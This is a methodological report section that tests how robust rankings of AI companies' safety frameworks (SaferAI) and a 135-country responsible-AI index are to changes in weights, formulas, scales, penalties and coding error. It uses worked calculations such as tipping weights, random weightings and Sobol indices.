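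The makers of a public ranking of practices should print both limits and the coverage beside each developer's score, and avoid numbered ranks where the ranges overlap. Mushkani plans to report in later releases where the ranking changes depending on how unknowns are treated. In the pilot, for example, OpenAI ranks first on the evidence score but below Anthropic on the optimistic score.

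## Testing whether a ranking survives other weights and formulas

After a team settles the codes and decides how to treat missing evidence, it still has to choose weights and a formula. Other people could reasonably choose differently, so a tester recalculates the ranking with other weights and formulas and checks which positions change. An outsider can do this if the team publishes the scores behind the totals.

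For SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues score each company's safety framework on how it identifies risks, analyses them, treats them with safeguards, and governs the process. The overall score is the plain average of these four dimensions, so each has a weight of 25%.

| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 34.25 |
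| OpenAI | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 33.25 |
| G42 | 17 | 18 | 24 | 38 | 24.25 |
| Meta | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 21.25 |
| Google DeepMind | 22 | 21 | 27 | 12 | 20.50 |
| Microsoft | 7 | 13 | 28 | 25 | 18.25 |
| Amazon | 11 | 16 | 23 | 21 | 17.75 |
| xAI | 22 | 21 | 5 | 16 | 16.00 |
| NVIDIA | 14 | 11 | 14 | 23 | 15.50 |
| Magic | 12 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 11.00 |
| Naver | 7 | 7 | 8 | 18 | 10.00 |
| Cohere | 7 | 5 | 12 | 7 | 7.75 |

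The averages and all later figures derived from this table are this report's own calculations. SaferAI rounds its scores to whole percentages, so each average could be off by up to half a point and the gap between two companies by up to one point. Microsoft and Amazon both have a published score of 18%, and xAI and NVIDIA both have 16%, so the order within each pair is a guess.

### Dropping one dimension

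The simplest test leaves out one dimension, averages the other three and ranks the companies again:

| Dimension left out | First five companies |
|---|---|
| Identification | Anthropic, OpenAI, G42, Microsoft, Meta |
| Analysis | Anthropic, OpenAI, G42, Google DeepMind, Microsoft |
| Treatment | Anthropic, OpenAI, G42, Meta, xAI |
| Governance | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind (tied), G42 |

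Without governance, OpenAI leads Anthropic by 32.7 to 29.3. G42 falls from third to fifth with 19.7, behind Meta and Google DeepMind at 23.3 each. These gaps are too large for rounding to explain. Without treatment, Anthropic's lead is only 0.3 points, so rounding could reverse it.

The test shows what a company's rank depends on, even though nobody would seriously propose rating risk management without governance. G42 ranks third because of its governance score, and xAI ranks eighth mainly because it scores 5% on treatment.

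The same test gives a more worrying result when applied to single criteria. One of SaferAI's 65 criteria covers whether bodies outside the company's board oversee decisions about risk. Anthropic scores 75% on it and OpenAI 0%. The only other criterion in the oversight group covers whether the board has a committee for such decisions, and Anthropic scores 25% on it and OpenAI 90%. Each criterion makes up half of the oversight group, the group is a fifth of governance, and governance is a quarter of the total, so each criterion counts for 2.5% of the total (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.25).

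Anthropic's first place in SaferAI's ratings depends on the first oversight criterion, though there is a good case for keeping it. If SaferAI dropped that criterion and gave its weight to the second, Anthropic's oversight score would fall from 50% to 25%, and OpenAI's would rise from 45% to 90%. Oversight counts for 5% of the total, so Anthropic would lose 1.25 points and OpenAI would gain 2.25, putting OpenAI ahead by 35.5 to 33.0. OpenAI would also lead, by 34.1 to 33.2, if SaferAI instead spread the weight over all the remaining criteria.

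### Finding the weight at which two companies swap

Dropping a dimension sets its weight to zero, which is an extreme change. A tipping weight is the weight at which two companies tie, and it shows how small a change would be enough. Suppose company A leads by b points on one dimension, while company B leads by a points on the average of the other three. If those three share the remaining weight equally, the companies tie when the dimension's weight is:

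tipping weight = a / (a + b)

Anthropic leads OpenAI by 14 points on governance, and OpenAI leads by 3.33 on the average of the other categories. The two would tie if governance had a weight of 3.33 / 17.33, or about 19%, instead of 25%, and OpenAI would lead at any lower weight. Because the published scores are rounded, the exact weight for a tie could be anywhere from 13% to 25%.

OpenAI also ranks first if identification gets more than 36% of the weight or analysis gets more than 34%. Anthropic stays ahead of OpenAI whatever the weight on treatment, because it leads on treatment and, narrowly, on the average of the other three dimensions.

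G42's third place is less sensitive to the choice of weights than Anthropic's first place, since Meta would pass G42 only if the weight on governance fell below 14%. Google DeepMind would pass Meta if the weight on treatment rose above 32% or the weight on analysis fell below 14%.

### Drawing weights at random

Tipping weights change one dimension at a time and keep the others equal. To cover every possible weighting, a tester can draw weights at random:

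1. For each dimension, draw a random number between 0 and 1 and take the negative of its natural logarithm. In a spreadsheet, this is −LN(RAND()).
2. Divide each of the four results by their sum, so that the weights add up to 1.
3. Calculate every company's score with these weights and record the ranking.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and count how often each company is ahead of each other one.

Taking the logarithm of each random number before dividing by the sum makes every weighting equally likely. Without this step, nearly equal weights would come up too often, and the ranking would look more stable than it is. The resulting weightings follow a Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to 1. *Computable Gap Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Governance in Children's Centres* (2026), which scores how well guidance from the UN children's agency UNICEF covers its own requirements, draws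 5,000 weightings from this distribution.

For two companies, no simulation is necessary. Let c be the gap between them on each dimension, positive where the first company leads. If the gaps are all different, the share of weightings in which the first company is ahead is:

share = sum, over each positive c_i, of the product over all j ≠ i of c_i / (c_i − c_j)

Anthropic's gaps to OpenAI are −6, −7, 3 and 14, which gives one product for each positive gap:

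- For 3: 3/9 × 3/10 × 3/(−11) = −0.027
- For 14: 14/20 × 14/21 × 14/11 = 0.594

The sum is 0.567, so Anthropic leads in about 57% of all weightings. Google DeepMind scores 7 points higher than Meta on treatment but 1, 6 and 3 points lower on the others, so it leads Meta in 7/8 × 7/13 × 7/10, or 33%, of weightings. Meta leads in the other 67%.

These percentages are shares of weightings, not probabilities that one company has the better framework. Many of the weightings are hard to defend, because in exactly half of them a single dimension counts for more than all the others together. A result of 57% is therefore no reason to treat the order at the top of SaferAI's ranking as a matter of chance, but it shows that the order depends on what the reader considers important.

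### Changing the formula

With a geometric mean, a strong dimension makes up for a weak one less than it does with an ordinary average. For four dimensions, multiply the scores and take the fourth root:

Anthropic: (26 × 21 × 41 × 49)^(1/4) = 32.4

OpenAI: (32 × 28 × 38 × 35)^(1/4) = 33.0

OpenAI takes first place because its scores are more even. The margin is small enough that rounding could in principle reverse it.

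The effect of an improvement on the total also depends on the formula. In the ordinary average, an extra point on any dimension adds 0.25 to the total. In the geometric mean, it adds about the total divided by four times the dimension's score. For Anthropic, that is 0.39 for analysis, where it scores 21%, and 0.17 for governance, where it scores 49%. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), the standard manual on building indices, notes that the geometric mean therefore gives those rated a stronger reason to work on their weakest areas.

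There is a good argument for a geometric mean in risk management, since a company can't treat a risk that it never identified. Stelling and colleagues suggest that gaps in identifying risks and setting tolerances may limit the activities that depend on those steps. But a geometric mean also gives very low scores a lot of influence. If xAI's treatment score rose from 5% to 10%, its ordinary average would rise by 1.25 points and its geometric mean by 2.6 points. Coders' judgements at the bottom of the scale would then matter more than those at the top.

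A single score of zero makes a geometric mean zero. All 12 companies score 0% on expressing their risk tolerance fully in numbers, so a geometric mean of the 65 criteria would give every company zero. The formula can be used on the dimension scores only because no company has a zero for a whole dimension.

Across the full table, the geometric mean swaps three pairs of neighbours: Anthropic and OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, and xAI and NVIDIA. The new order still has a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with the original. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which ranks countries by how prepared they are for the possibility of sentient AI, reports a correlation of 0.982 between its two formulas, yet Italy drops from 24th to 29th. A high correlation therefore can't replace a list of the positions that changed.

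### Why equal weights are still a choice

Stelling and colleagues weight the four dimensions equally, and weight the criteria within each dimension by their own judgment of importance. The OECD warns that equal weights can hide a lack of evidence or agreement on what the weights should be.

Equal weighting can apply to dimensions or to individual criteria, and this choice also affects the ranking. SaferAI has 9 criteria for identification, 15 for analysis, 21 for treatment and 20 for governance. When the four dimensions count equally, an identification criterion makes up 2.8% of the total on average, and a treatment criterion 1.2%. Weighting all criteria equally instead would give the dimensions weights of 14%, 23%, 32% and 31%. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI would grow from 1.0 to 2.8 points, and Microsoft would rise from sixth to fourth.

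Equal weights don't give the dimensions equal influence on the ranking, because a dimension separates the companies more when its scores vary more. If all companies had the same analysis score, analysis would have no effect on their order, whatever its weight. The standard deviation of the scores is 12.6 points for governance and only 7.2 for analysis.

The weight in the formula is called the nominal weight. The effective weight also reflects spread and the correlations between dimensions:

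effective weight = nominal weight × covariance of the dimension with the overall score / variance of the overall score

In a spreadsheet, this is the nominal weight multiplied by SLOPE(dimension scores, overall scores).

| Dimension | Nominal weight | Standard deviation | Effective weight | Squared correlation with overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 25% | 8.3 | 20% | 0.67 |
| Analysis | 25% | 7.2 | 17% | 0.60 |
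| Treatment | 25% | 11.7 | 31% | 0.79 |
| Governance | 25% | 12.6 | 31% | 0.70 |

Treatment and governance together account for 63% of the variation in overall scores, although they have only half the nominal weight.

The last column uses a different measure, which Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) prefer in *Ratings and rankings* because effective weights can be negative. It is how much the variance of the overall score would fall, on average, if one dimension were held fixed. When the relationship between the dimension and the overall score is a straight line, this equals their squared correlation. The values overlap, so they don't add up to 1. Analysis matters least on both measures, but governance matters slightly more than identification on one and much more on the other.

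Paruolo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a university dean who scores publications, teaching and administration on a scale with the same spread and weights them equally. If teaching and administration correlate at 0.7 and neither correlates with publications, teaching still has almost three times the importance of publications, because teaching and administration scores tend to rise and fall together. *Purely analytic composites* (2026) makes the same point about any index that adds up standardised indicators.

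Real indices can have a larger gap between an indicator's nominal weight and its influence on the overall score. In the 2008 university ranking of the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, the ratio of teachers to students had a nominal weight of 20% and recruiters' opinions had 10%. Paruolo and colleagues found squared correlations with the overall score of 0.19 for the ratio and 0.45 for recruiters' opinions. Sometimes no set of positive weights can give every indicator its intended importance. *Weights and importance in composite indicators* (Becker, Saisana and colleagues, 2017) offers three tools for examining how weights actually affect an index.

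SaferAI should not necessarily even out the effective weights. Governance scores may vary more because companies really differ more in governance, and removing the difference in spread would hide this. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while risk analysis for advanced AI may still need new methods.

Dividing each dimension by its standard deviation is still a common choice and worth testing. It produces the same ranking as nominal weights of 28%, 33%, 20% and 19%, which put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic by 32.5 to 31.7. However, the standard deviations change with each edition, so a company's position could move because other companies' scores had spread out.

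### Changing several things at once

Each test so far has changed one choice and kept the others fixed. With five choices that have three options each, this covers 11 of the 243 possible combinations. Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola (2005), in *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment*, recommend a more thorough approach. Uncertainty analysis measures how far the results move when all the choices vary together, and sensitivity analysis identifies which choices cause the movement.

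The OECD handbook lists what to vary:

- which indicators to include
- errors in the data
- how to fill in missing values
- how to put indicators on a common scale
- how to set the weights, and their values
- how to combine the scores

A small version for SaferAI combines three sets of weights with two formulas. The weights are equal, in proportion to the number of criteria (14, 23, 32 and 31%), or adjusted for spread (28, 33, 20 and 19%). A weighted geometric mean raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. The table gives each company's rank in all six combinations:

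| Company | Equal, average | Equal, geometric | By criteria, average | By criteria, geometric | Adjusted for spread, average | Adjusted for spread, geometric | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1–2 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1–2 |
| G42 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3–4 |
| Meta | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3–5 |
| Google DeepMind | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5–6 |
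| Microsoft | 6 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 4–8 |
| Amazon | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6–7 |
| xAI | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 6–9 |
| NVIDIA | 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8–9 |
| Magic | 10 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10–11 |
| Naver | 11 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 10–11 |
| Cohere | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Anthropic and OpenAI each come first three times and are always at least eight points ahead of the third company. SaferAI's data therefore support the claim that these two lead, but not that Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI. Microsoft has the widest interval because it is strong on treatment and governance and weak on the other two dimensions. Companies in the middle of a ranking often move the most, as Adams and colleagues also found for the Global Index on Responsible AI.

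The six combinations don't account for coding errors. If SaferAI's coders had given Anthropic 50% instead of 75% for oversight bodies outside the board, its lead over OpenAI would have shrunk by 0.6 points. A fuller test would add random errors to the codes in every run, sized according to how often coders disagree. SaferAI has no disagreement rate because it didn't double-code its scores.

A full analysis usually involves thousands of random combinations of weights and formulas. The highest and lowest ranks then become less useful, because a single unusual combination can set them and more runs can only widen the range between them. It's better to report the median and the range that contains the middle 90% of ranks, and to say that this is the range reported.

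Some combinations are impossible. Standardised scores, for example, are negative for every company below the average, so they can't be used in a geometric mean. The tester should list the combinations left out.

### Finding which choice matters

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, divide the variation in a result among the choices that cause it. There are two for each choice:

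first-order index = variance of the average result for each option / total variance

total index = average variance that remains when all the other choices are fixed / total variance

The first-order index measures the effect of a choice by itself. The total index also includes its interactions, which are effects that appear only in combination with another choice.

Take Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in the six combinations, in points:

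| Weights | Average | Geometric mean | Mean of the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.0 | −0.7 | 0.2 |
| By number of criteria | 2.8 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Adjusted for spread | −0.8 | −2.3 | −1.5 |
| Mean of the column | 1.0 | −0.6 | 0.2 |

The variance of the six leads is 2.73 (dividing by the number of values). The variance of the three row means is 2.05, so the first-order index for the weights is 2.05 / 2.73, or 0.75. The variance of the two column means is 0.68, so the index for the formula is 0.25. The two indices add up to almost exactly 1, so the weights and the formula barely interact. A debate over whether Anthropic or OpenAI is ahead should therefore focus mainly on the weights.

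G42 loses third place only when the formula and the weights both change. Starting from SaferAI's own method, it stays third if only the formula changes, or if only the weights change to either of the other sets. When the geometric mean is combined with the weights adjusted for spread, Meta passes G42 by 21.7 to 21.6. Testing one change at a time would miss this. The margin is well within rounding error, but ranks often depend on margins this small.

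G42's six ranks are 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 4, with a variance of 0.139. The calculation for weights runs as follows:

1. The average rank is 3 with equal weights, 3 with weights by criteria and 3.5 with weights adjusted for spread. The variance of these averages is 0.056, so the first-order index is 0.40.
2. With the ordinary average fixed, G42's rank never changes, so the variance is 0. With the geometric mean fixed, the ranks are 3, 3 and 4, with a variance of 0.222. The average of the two is 0.111, so the total index is 0.80.

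For the formula, the first-order index is 0.20 and the total index is 0.60. The first-order indices add up to 0.60, so the other 40% of the variance comes from the interaction. A choice is safe to ignore if its total index is near zero, but a low first-order index isn't enough to show this because it leaves out interactions.

With more choices, or with weights that vary continuously, it's impossible to list every combination, and the tester has to estimate the indices from random ones:

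1. Make a table A with N rows, each a random setting of all k choices, and a second table B in the same way.
2. For each choice, copy table A but take that choice's column from table B.
3. Calculate the result for every row of A, B and the k copies, which takes N × (k + 2) runs.
4. For the total index, average the squared differences between the results from A and from the copy, then divide by twice the variance of the results.
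5. For the first-order index, subtract A's result from the copy's, multiply by B's result, average over all rows and divide by the variance.

With five choices and 1,000 rows, the index has to be recalculated 7,000 times, which an ordinary laptop can do in seconds for an index of this size. The method assumes the choices vary independently, so it doesn't work directly if some combinations are ruled out. The results also depend on the ranges the tester sets. If the weights may vary widely and there are only two similar formulas, the weights will appear to matter most.

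### Choosing alternatives that are worth testing

The results of all these tests depend heavily on which alternatives the tester allows. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), which rates industries on how much AI could change them, lets each weight vary by five percentage points either way. No two of the five industries tested swap places in more than 5% of the draws of the weights, and the paper concludes that the data, not the weights, determine the order.

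Applied to SaferAI's table, the same range produces an equally reassuring result:

| Range for each weight | Anthropic ahead of OpenAI | Meta ahead of Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 30% | 97.5% | 100% |
| 15% to 35% | 80% | 87% |
| 0% to 100% | 57% | 67% |

To repeat the first two rows, a reader can draw three weights at random from the range, assign the remainder to the fourth, and discard the draw if the fourth falls outside the range. Both of SaferAI's orderings would count as robust under a 5% limit on swaps. However, Meta's lead over Google DeepMind is smaller than the possible rounding error, and both alternative sets of weights in the six combinations fall outside the 20% to 30% range.

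Authors can make an index look stable in other ways, often unintentionally. *The Sentience Readiness Index* quotes Saltelli's warning that an index without rigorous testing can be "constructed to tell any story", but it varies the weights of only the two heaviest categories, also by five points. Authors can also describe their results generously. *Computable Gap Assessment* ranks the requirements in UNICEF's guidance by priority, based partly on a readiness score for each. Calculating that score with the 70th or 90th percentile instead of the 80th gave rankings with Kendall's taus of 0.69 and 0.64 against the original. The paper reports no "structural reversal", but if there were no ties, taus of that size mean that about one pair of requirements in six changed order (own calculation).

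Critics who want to discredit a ranking can instead test every possible weighting, include formulas that nobody would use and report the widest intervals. If only identification counted, OpenAI would lead, Anthropic would be second and xAI would tie with Google DeepMind, but that is little reason to doubt a rating of risk management as a whole.

An alternative is reasonable if a competent person who accepts the purpose of the index could defend it. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a proposed test of how well AI systems that control robots can be governed, suggests at least three named sets of weights (equal, heavier on capability and heavier on accountability) and asks testers to flag every change in the ranking order. Named sets are easier to judge than random ones because each has a reason behind it. A team can also ask experts to divide 100 points among the dimensions and use the range of their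 answers. According to the OECD, this works for up to 10 or 12 indicators but becomes too demanding with more.

Alternative formulas should be tested in the same way. A geometric mean is a reasonable alternative if a weakness in one dimension undermines the others. Methods that use only the order of companies on each dimension, such as Borda and Copeland, suit readers who trust the order of the scores more than the gaps between them.

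The team should write down the alternative weights and formulas, and the reason for each, before it calculates any rankings. It should then publish every result in a table, including those that change first place, so that readers who object to one alternative can remove it and see what remains.

The OECD says robustness is "certainly not" enough to guarantee a sensible index. If the dimensions nearly duplicate one another, almost any weights will give the same order. The ranking in the AI Safety Index would probably pass the tests for this reason, since five of its six domains are closely correlated. Its stability could reflect either real differences between the companies or a halo effect.

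## A full robustness audit of a 135-country index

The Global Index on Responsible AI has one of the more detailed robustness audits of any AI governance rating. In *Global Index on Responsible AI Conceptual Framework and Methodology*, Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026) recalculated the ranking of 135 countries and jurisdictions 47 times. Outsiders can repeat part of the audit using the published scores.

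Apart from the penalty for harmful government uses of AI, the index has 17 indicators on policy, 5 on civil society engagement and 15 on enabling conditions. Adeleke and colleagues call these three groups pillars. With each pillar averaged across the five dimensions, the formula is:

score = (0.6 × policy + 0.1 × civil society + 0.3 × enabling conditions) × penalty

Norway, for example, ranks first with a score of 75.26, based on pillar scores of 71.20, 42.94 and 94.14 and no penalty. The policy and civil society scores, which together carry 70% of the weight, come from the survey of country researchers.

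The weights go back to the first edition, when the core team divided 100 points among the pillars, giving 80 to government frameworks and actions and 20 to non-state actors. Policy now counts six times as much as civil society, partly because Adeleke and colleagues consider the civil society data less comparable between countries.

### The 47 recalculations

For the audit, Adeleke and colleagues adapted the COIN Tool, a free Excel workbook from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). They call the audit independent but don't name the auditor. Adams and colleagues thank Daniela Benavente for a statistical review of the index. Benavente also co-wrote the methodology and the COIN Tool's manual.

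Most of the recalculations combine a way of putting indicators on a common scale, a set of weights and a formula. Five of the scales are linear, meaning that they only stretch or shift the original values:

- the index's own method
- min-max, which sets the lowest country at 0 and the highest at 100
- a version that keeps zero at 0 and sets only the highest country at 100
- goalposts, which use the lowest and highest values possible in theory
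- z-scores, which give every indicator an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10

Two other scales are non-linear. One places the median of the positive scores at 50, and the other replaces each score with the country's percentile. The audit combines each of the seven scales with three weightings (the index's own, equal and random) and two ways of averaging (an ordinary average and a geometric mean), which makes 42 recalculations.

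The other five use only the order of the countries. Two rank countries by their average or median rank across the indicators. Another two use the Borda method, which awards points for each indicator. With 135 countries, the first gets 134 points, the second 133 and the last none. The method adds up these points, either with the index's weights or with equal ones. Equal weights reduce the policy pillar from 60% to 46% of the total, because it has 17 of the 37 indicators (own calculation).

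The Copeland method compares countries in pairs. In each pair, a country receives the weight of every pillar on which it outscores the other (Becker, Benavente and colleagues, 2019, *COIN Tool User Guide*). A country with more than half the total weight wins the pair and gets 1 point, while the loser gets −1. Italy outscores Norway on policy and civil society, so it wins by 0.7 to 0.3. Norway leads by almost 17 points on enabling conditions, which puts it ahead in the published ranking, but the size of a lead doesn't affect the Copeland result.

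The Copeland method has a serious flaw as a test with these weights. Policy carries more than half the weight, so the country with the higher policy score wins every pairwise comparison, and the method ranks countries by policy alone. Norway would be fifth, and South Africa would be about 88th instead of 77th (own calculations, ignoring penalties).

### How far countries moved

The published rank intervals cover only the 15 recalculations with a linear scale and an ordinary average. Adeleke and colleagues also drop each country's best and worst rank, which leaves 13 ranks per country. They report that the interval spans five places or fewer for 32.6% of countries and ten or fewer for 65.2%. A country's published rank can be near one end of its interval. South Africa, for example, could rise 29 places but fall only two.

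| Country | Published rank | Published interval |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 1 |
| Chile | 14 | 14–23 |
| China | 42 | 40–72 |
| North Macedonia | 58 | 31–62 |
| South Africa | 77 | 48–79 |
| Kosovo | 103 | 99–104 |
| Belarus | 111 | 102–131 |

Nine countries, mostly in the middle of the ranking, have intervals more than 20 places wide (own count).

South Africa's interval is wide because of the weights. It scores only 10.81 on policy but 43.73 on civil society and 62.72 on enabling conditions. If each pillar counted for a third, it would rise to 49th, near the top of its interval. But equal weights more than triple the weight of civil society. Restoring the first edition's four-to-one ratio of policy to civil society, with weights of 56%, 14% and 30%, would lift South Africa only to 73rd (own calculations). Its published rank is therefore more stable under modest changes in the weights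 than the interval suggests.

Equal weights would put China 47th (own calculation), so they don't explain its interval. The way the penalty interacts with the scale is a more likely cause. China has the maximum penalty, which removes 10% of its score. On the index's own scale, it loses 4.8 points, or about a quarter of the standard deviation between countries. Z-scores cluster around 50, so if the totals had an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the same 10% penalty would take 5.7 points from China, more than half a standard deviation.

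Rescaling the totals in this way before applying the penalties moves China from 42nd to about 50th and Belarus from 111th to 127th, even though it leaves the order before penalties unchanged. Real z-scores would probably move them further, because averages of many indicators vary less than single indicators. The published intervals fit this explanation, averaging 12.5 places for the 35 countries with a penalty and 8.2 for the other 100 (own calculations). Adeleke and colleagues could avoid the problem by converting every set of totals back to the original scale before applying the penalty.

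The audit doesn't test whether there should be a penalty or how large it should be. Without the penalty, the Netherlands would lead with 77.2 points, followed by France with 75.6 and Norway with 75.3 (own calculation). Norway's first place is therefore stable only if one accepts the penalty.

### Leaving out indicators and filling gaps

Adeleke and colleagues also left out one indicator at a time, using only the index's main formula. Leaving out the share of electricity from low-carbon sources had the largest effect, with "combined" rank shifts of 34 places, followed by cultural and linguistic diversity with 30 and access to redress with 24. Leaving out any of the five civil society indicators had less effect because that pillar has a low weight.

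If 34 is the total number of places moved by all 135 countries, the average country moved only a quarter of a place, which seems too little. The low-carbon indicator makes up 3% of the score, and its weight would pass to the rule of law, with which it correlates at only 0.14. A country that scored 40 points higher on low-carbon electricity than on the rule of law would lose 1.2 points, more than twice the average gap between countries next to each other in the ranking (own calculations). The figure of 34 may cover only the largest shifts, which could be checked against a list of each country's new rank.

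The enabling conditions data have some gaps, although the average indicator covers 96.4% of countries. When no earlier figure was available, Adeleke and colleagues usually filled a gap with the average for countries in the same region and income group. They compared the ranking that used these estimates with one that left them out. Palestine and Antigua and Barbuda moved by ten places or more, and Hong Kong, Oman and Ukraine moved by at least four.

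Adeleke and colleagues reasonably prefer to fill gaps with data on the same indicator from similar countries, since leaving a gap unfilled amounts to filling it with the average of the country's other indicators in the group. But the test only compares two guesses, and both could be wrong even if they agree.

This matters most for Kosovo, which lacks data on 7 of the 15 enabling conditions. It scores zero on policy, so enabling conditions provide 98% of its points (own calculation). Its interval is still only five places wide because every recalculation uses the same estimates for the missing data.

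The test also doesn't cover evidence that country researchers failed to find. If they record no policy framework for an indicator, they enter zero for that part of the score, so missed documents lower the score without appearing as missing data.

### Do the reasons for the narrower intervals hold up?

Adeleke and colleagues give three main reasons for basing the intervals on linear scales and ordinary averages. They consider the results easier to interpret and closer to the index's own method. They argue that rank-based methods discard the size of the gaps between countries, and often the index's structure too. Finally, they argue that geometric means are too sensitive to zeros and uneven scores, which are common because AI governance is so new.

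There is good reason to exclude the rank-based methods. Someone who accepts the three pillars has little reason to replace them with a plain average of 37 ranks, and the Copeland method reduces the index to one pillar. However, the exclusion also removes the six recalculations that combine a non-linear scale with an ordinary average. Adeleke and colleagues found that these moved ranks relatively little, so including them would have broadened the test without changing the results much.

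The argument about zeros is weaker, because the audit already softens their effect. Adeleke and colleagues add 50 to each pillar score before taking the geometric mean, then subtract 50 from the result. Bahrain has a zero for civil society, so an ordinary geometric mean would reduce its total from 30.5 to zero. With the adjustment, it scores 28.9 and stays in 75th place. South Africa would fall from 77th to 80th with the index's weights, and from 49th to 50th with equal weights (own calculations from the published pillar scores).

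These examples suggest that the geometric mean wouldn't widen every interval by much, but Adeleke and colleagues report that it moved ranks more than almost any other choice, especially with equal weights. If so, readers need to see which countries it affected.

A geometric mean would also suit part of the index's purpose. The penalty is meant to keep good policies from fully offsetting harmful government uses of AI, and it is reasonable to ask whether good general conditions should fully offset weak policy.

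The best solution is to publish two ranges of ranks for each country. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026) does this, with and without two methods that derive weights from the data. Adeleke and colleagues could do the same with and without the geometric means, and explain separately why Copeland isn't a useful test for this index.

### Why these are not confidence intervals

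Adeleke and colleagues sometimes misleadingly call their ranges "confidence intervals". A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in about 95% of repeated random samples. The 15 calculations aren't a random sample of all reasonable methods, and there is no true rank that they estimate with random error, so keeping 13 of the 15 results doesn't give an 87% chance that a country's rank lies in the interval.

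The results also depend on how many similar methods the audit includes. With an ordinary average, switching from one linear scale to another is mostly equivalent to changing the indicators' weights. Adding five more scales that closely resembled min-max would have made the extreme results a smaller share of the total without providing any new information about the index.

The random weights add less variety than a reader might expect, because the COIN Tool draws them only once, within a set range around the original weights. In the manual's example, the range is 20% either way, which would keep policy's weight between 48% and 72%. Adeleke and colleagues don't report the range they used. Becker and colleagues warn that the tool's intervals don't represent a formal sample of possible methods and recommend running a full simulation in other software.

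### When the codes themselves are uncertain

The audit supports a narrower claim than Adeleke and colleagues' conclusion that it "confirms that the index is reliable", because all 47 recalculations start from the same survey codes. Paruolo and colleagues note that the kind of analysis the audit follows requires researchers to model every source of uncertainty explicitly, but Adeleke and colleagues did not model coding errors.

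The survey's *Invitation to Collaborate*, addressed to research organisations in Europe and North America, mentions about 20 hours of training. Country researchers found documents in the original languages, coded them and justified their decisions. A coordinator or regional supervisor checked each questionnaire for gaps, then a global reviewer assessed the codes and evidence. Reviewers could return a questionnaire several times, and a central team looked for inconsistencies between countries.

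These checks probably removed many mistakes, but like SaferAI's reviews, they don't measure agreement between independent coders. Neither the methodology nor the main report gives an agreement rate, kappa or alpha.

The project used one researcher in each country, according to Media Party (2026), an event for journalists. A low score can therefore reflect either weak policies or a strict researcher. If Chile's researcher were strict enough to lower its policy score by 10 points, Chile would lose 5.8 points overall and fall from 14th to 23rd (own calculation), the lowest rank in its published interval. That interval doesn't account for differences in how strictly researchers score.

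A single coding decision can also change a country's rank, and the type of document matters more than whether it is binding. A procurement indicator has a maximum of 22 raw points. A draft framework gets 1 point for its type, a guideline gets 7 and stronger adopted documents get 10 to 12. For some types, binding status adds one more point. If Directive No. 44 is Chile's only procurement framework, losing the point for binding status would lower its overall score by 0.17 points, too little to put it behind Bulgaria. But if a second coder called the directive a guideline instead of a policy, Chile would lose at least 0.52 points and drop a place (own calculations).

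The researchers for the 21 European Union countries in the index jointly decided that the AI Act and two other EU laws could count as national frameworks on 10 of the 17 policy indicators. Adams and colleagues attribute much of these countries' strong performance to the three laws. This coding decision is defensible because the laws are binding in those countries, but every recalculation depends on it.

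*The Sentience Readiness Index* offers a partial model for testing the codes. It reports an average standard deviation of 4.39 points between scoring rounds for the 15 jurisdictions scored at least three times. If Chile's score in the Global Index on Responsible AI rose or fell by that much while the other scores stayed fixed, Chile could rank anywhere from 8th to 21st (own calculation). The two indices measure different things, so this only illustrates how much scoring variation could affect the rankings.

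The Global Index on Responsible AI could measure its coding error without hiring a second researcher in every country. Researchers in countries that share a language, such as Peru and Chile, could code each other's archived documents without seeing the original codes. Doing this for 20 countries would give 340 pairs of scores on the policy indicators. The team could publish the agreement figures, then add errors of the size those figures imply to the codes in each recalculation. A smaller number of new searches would show how often the original researchers missed documents.
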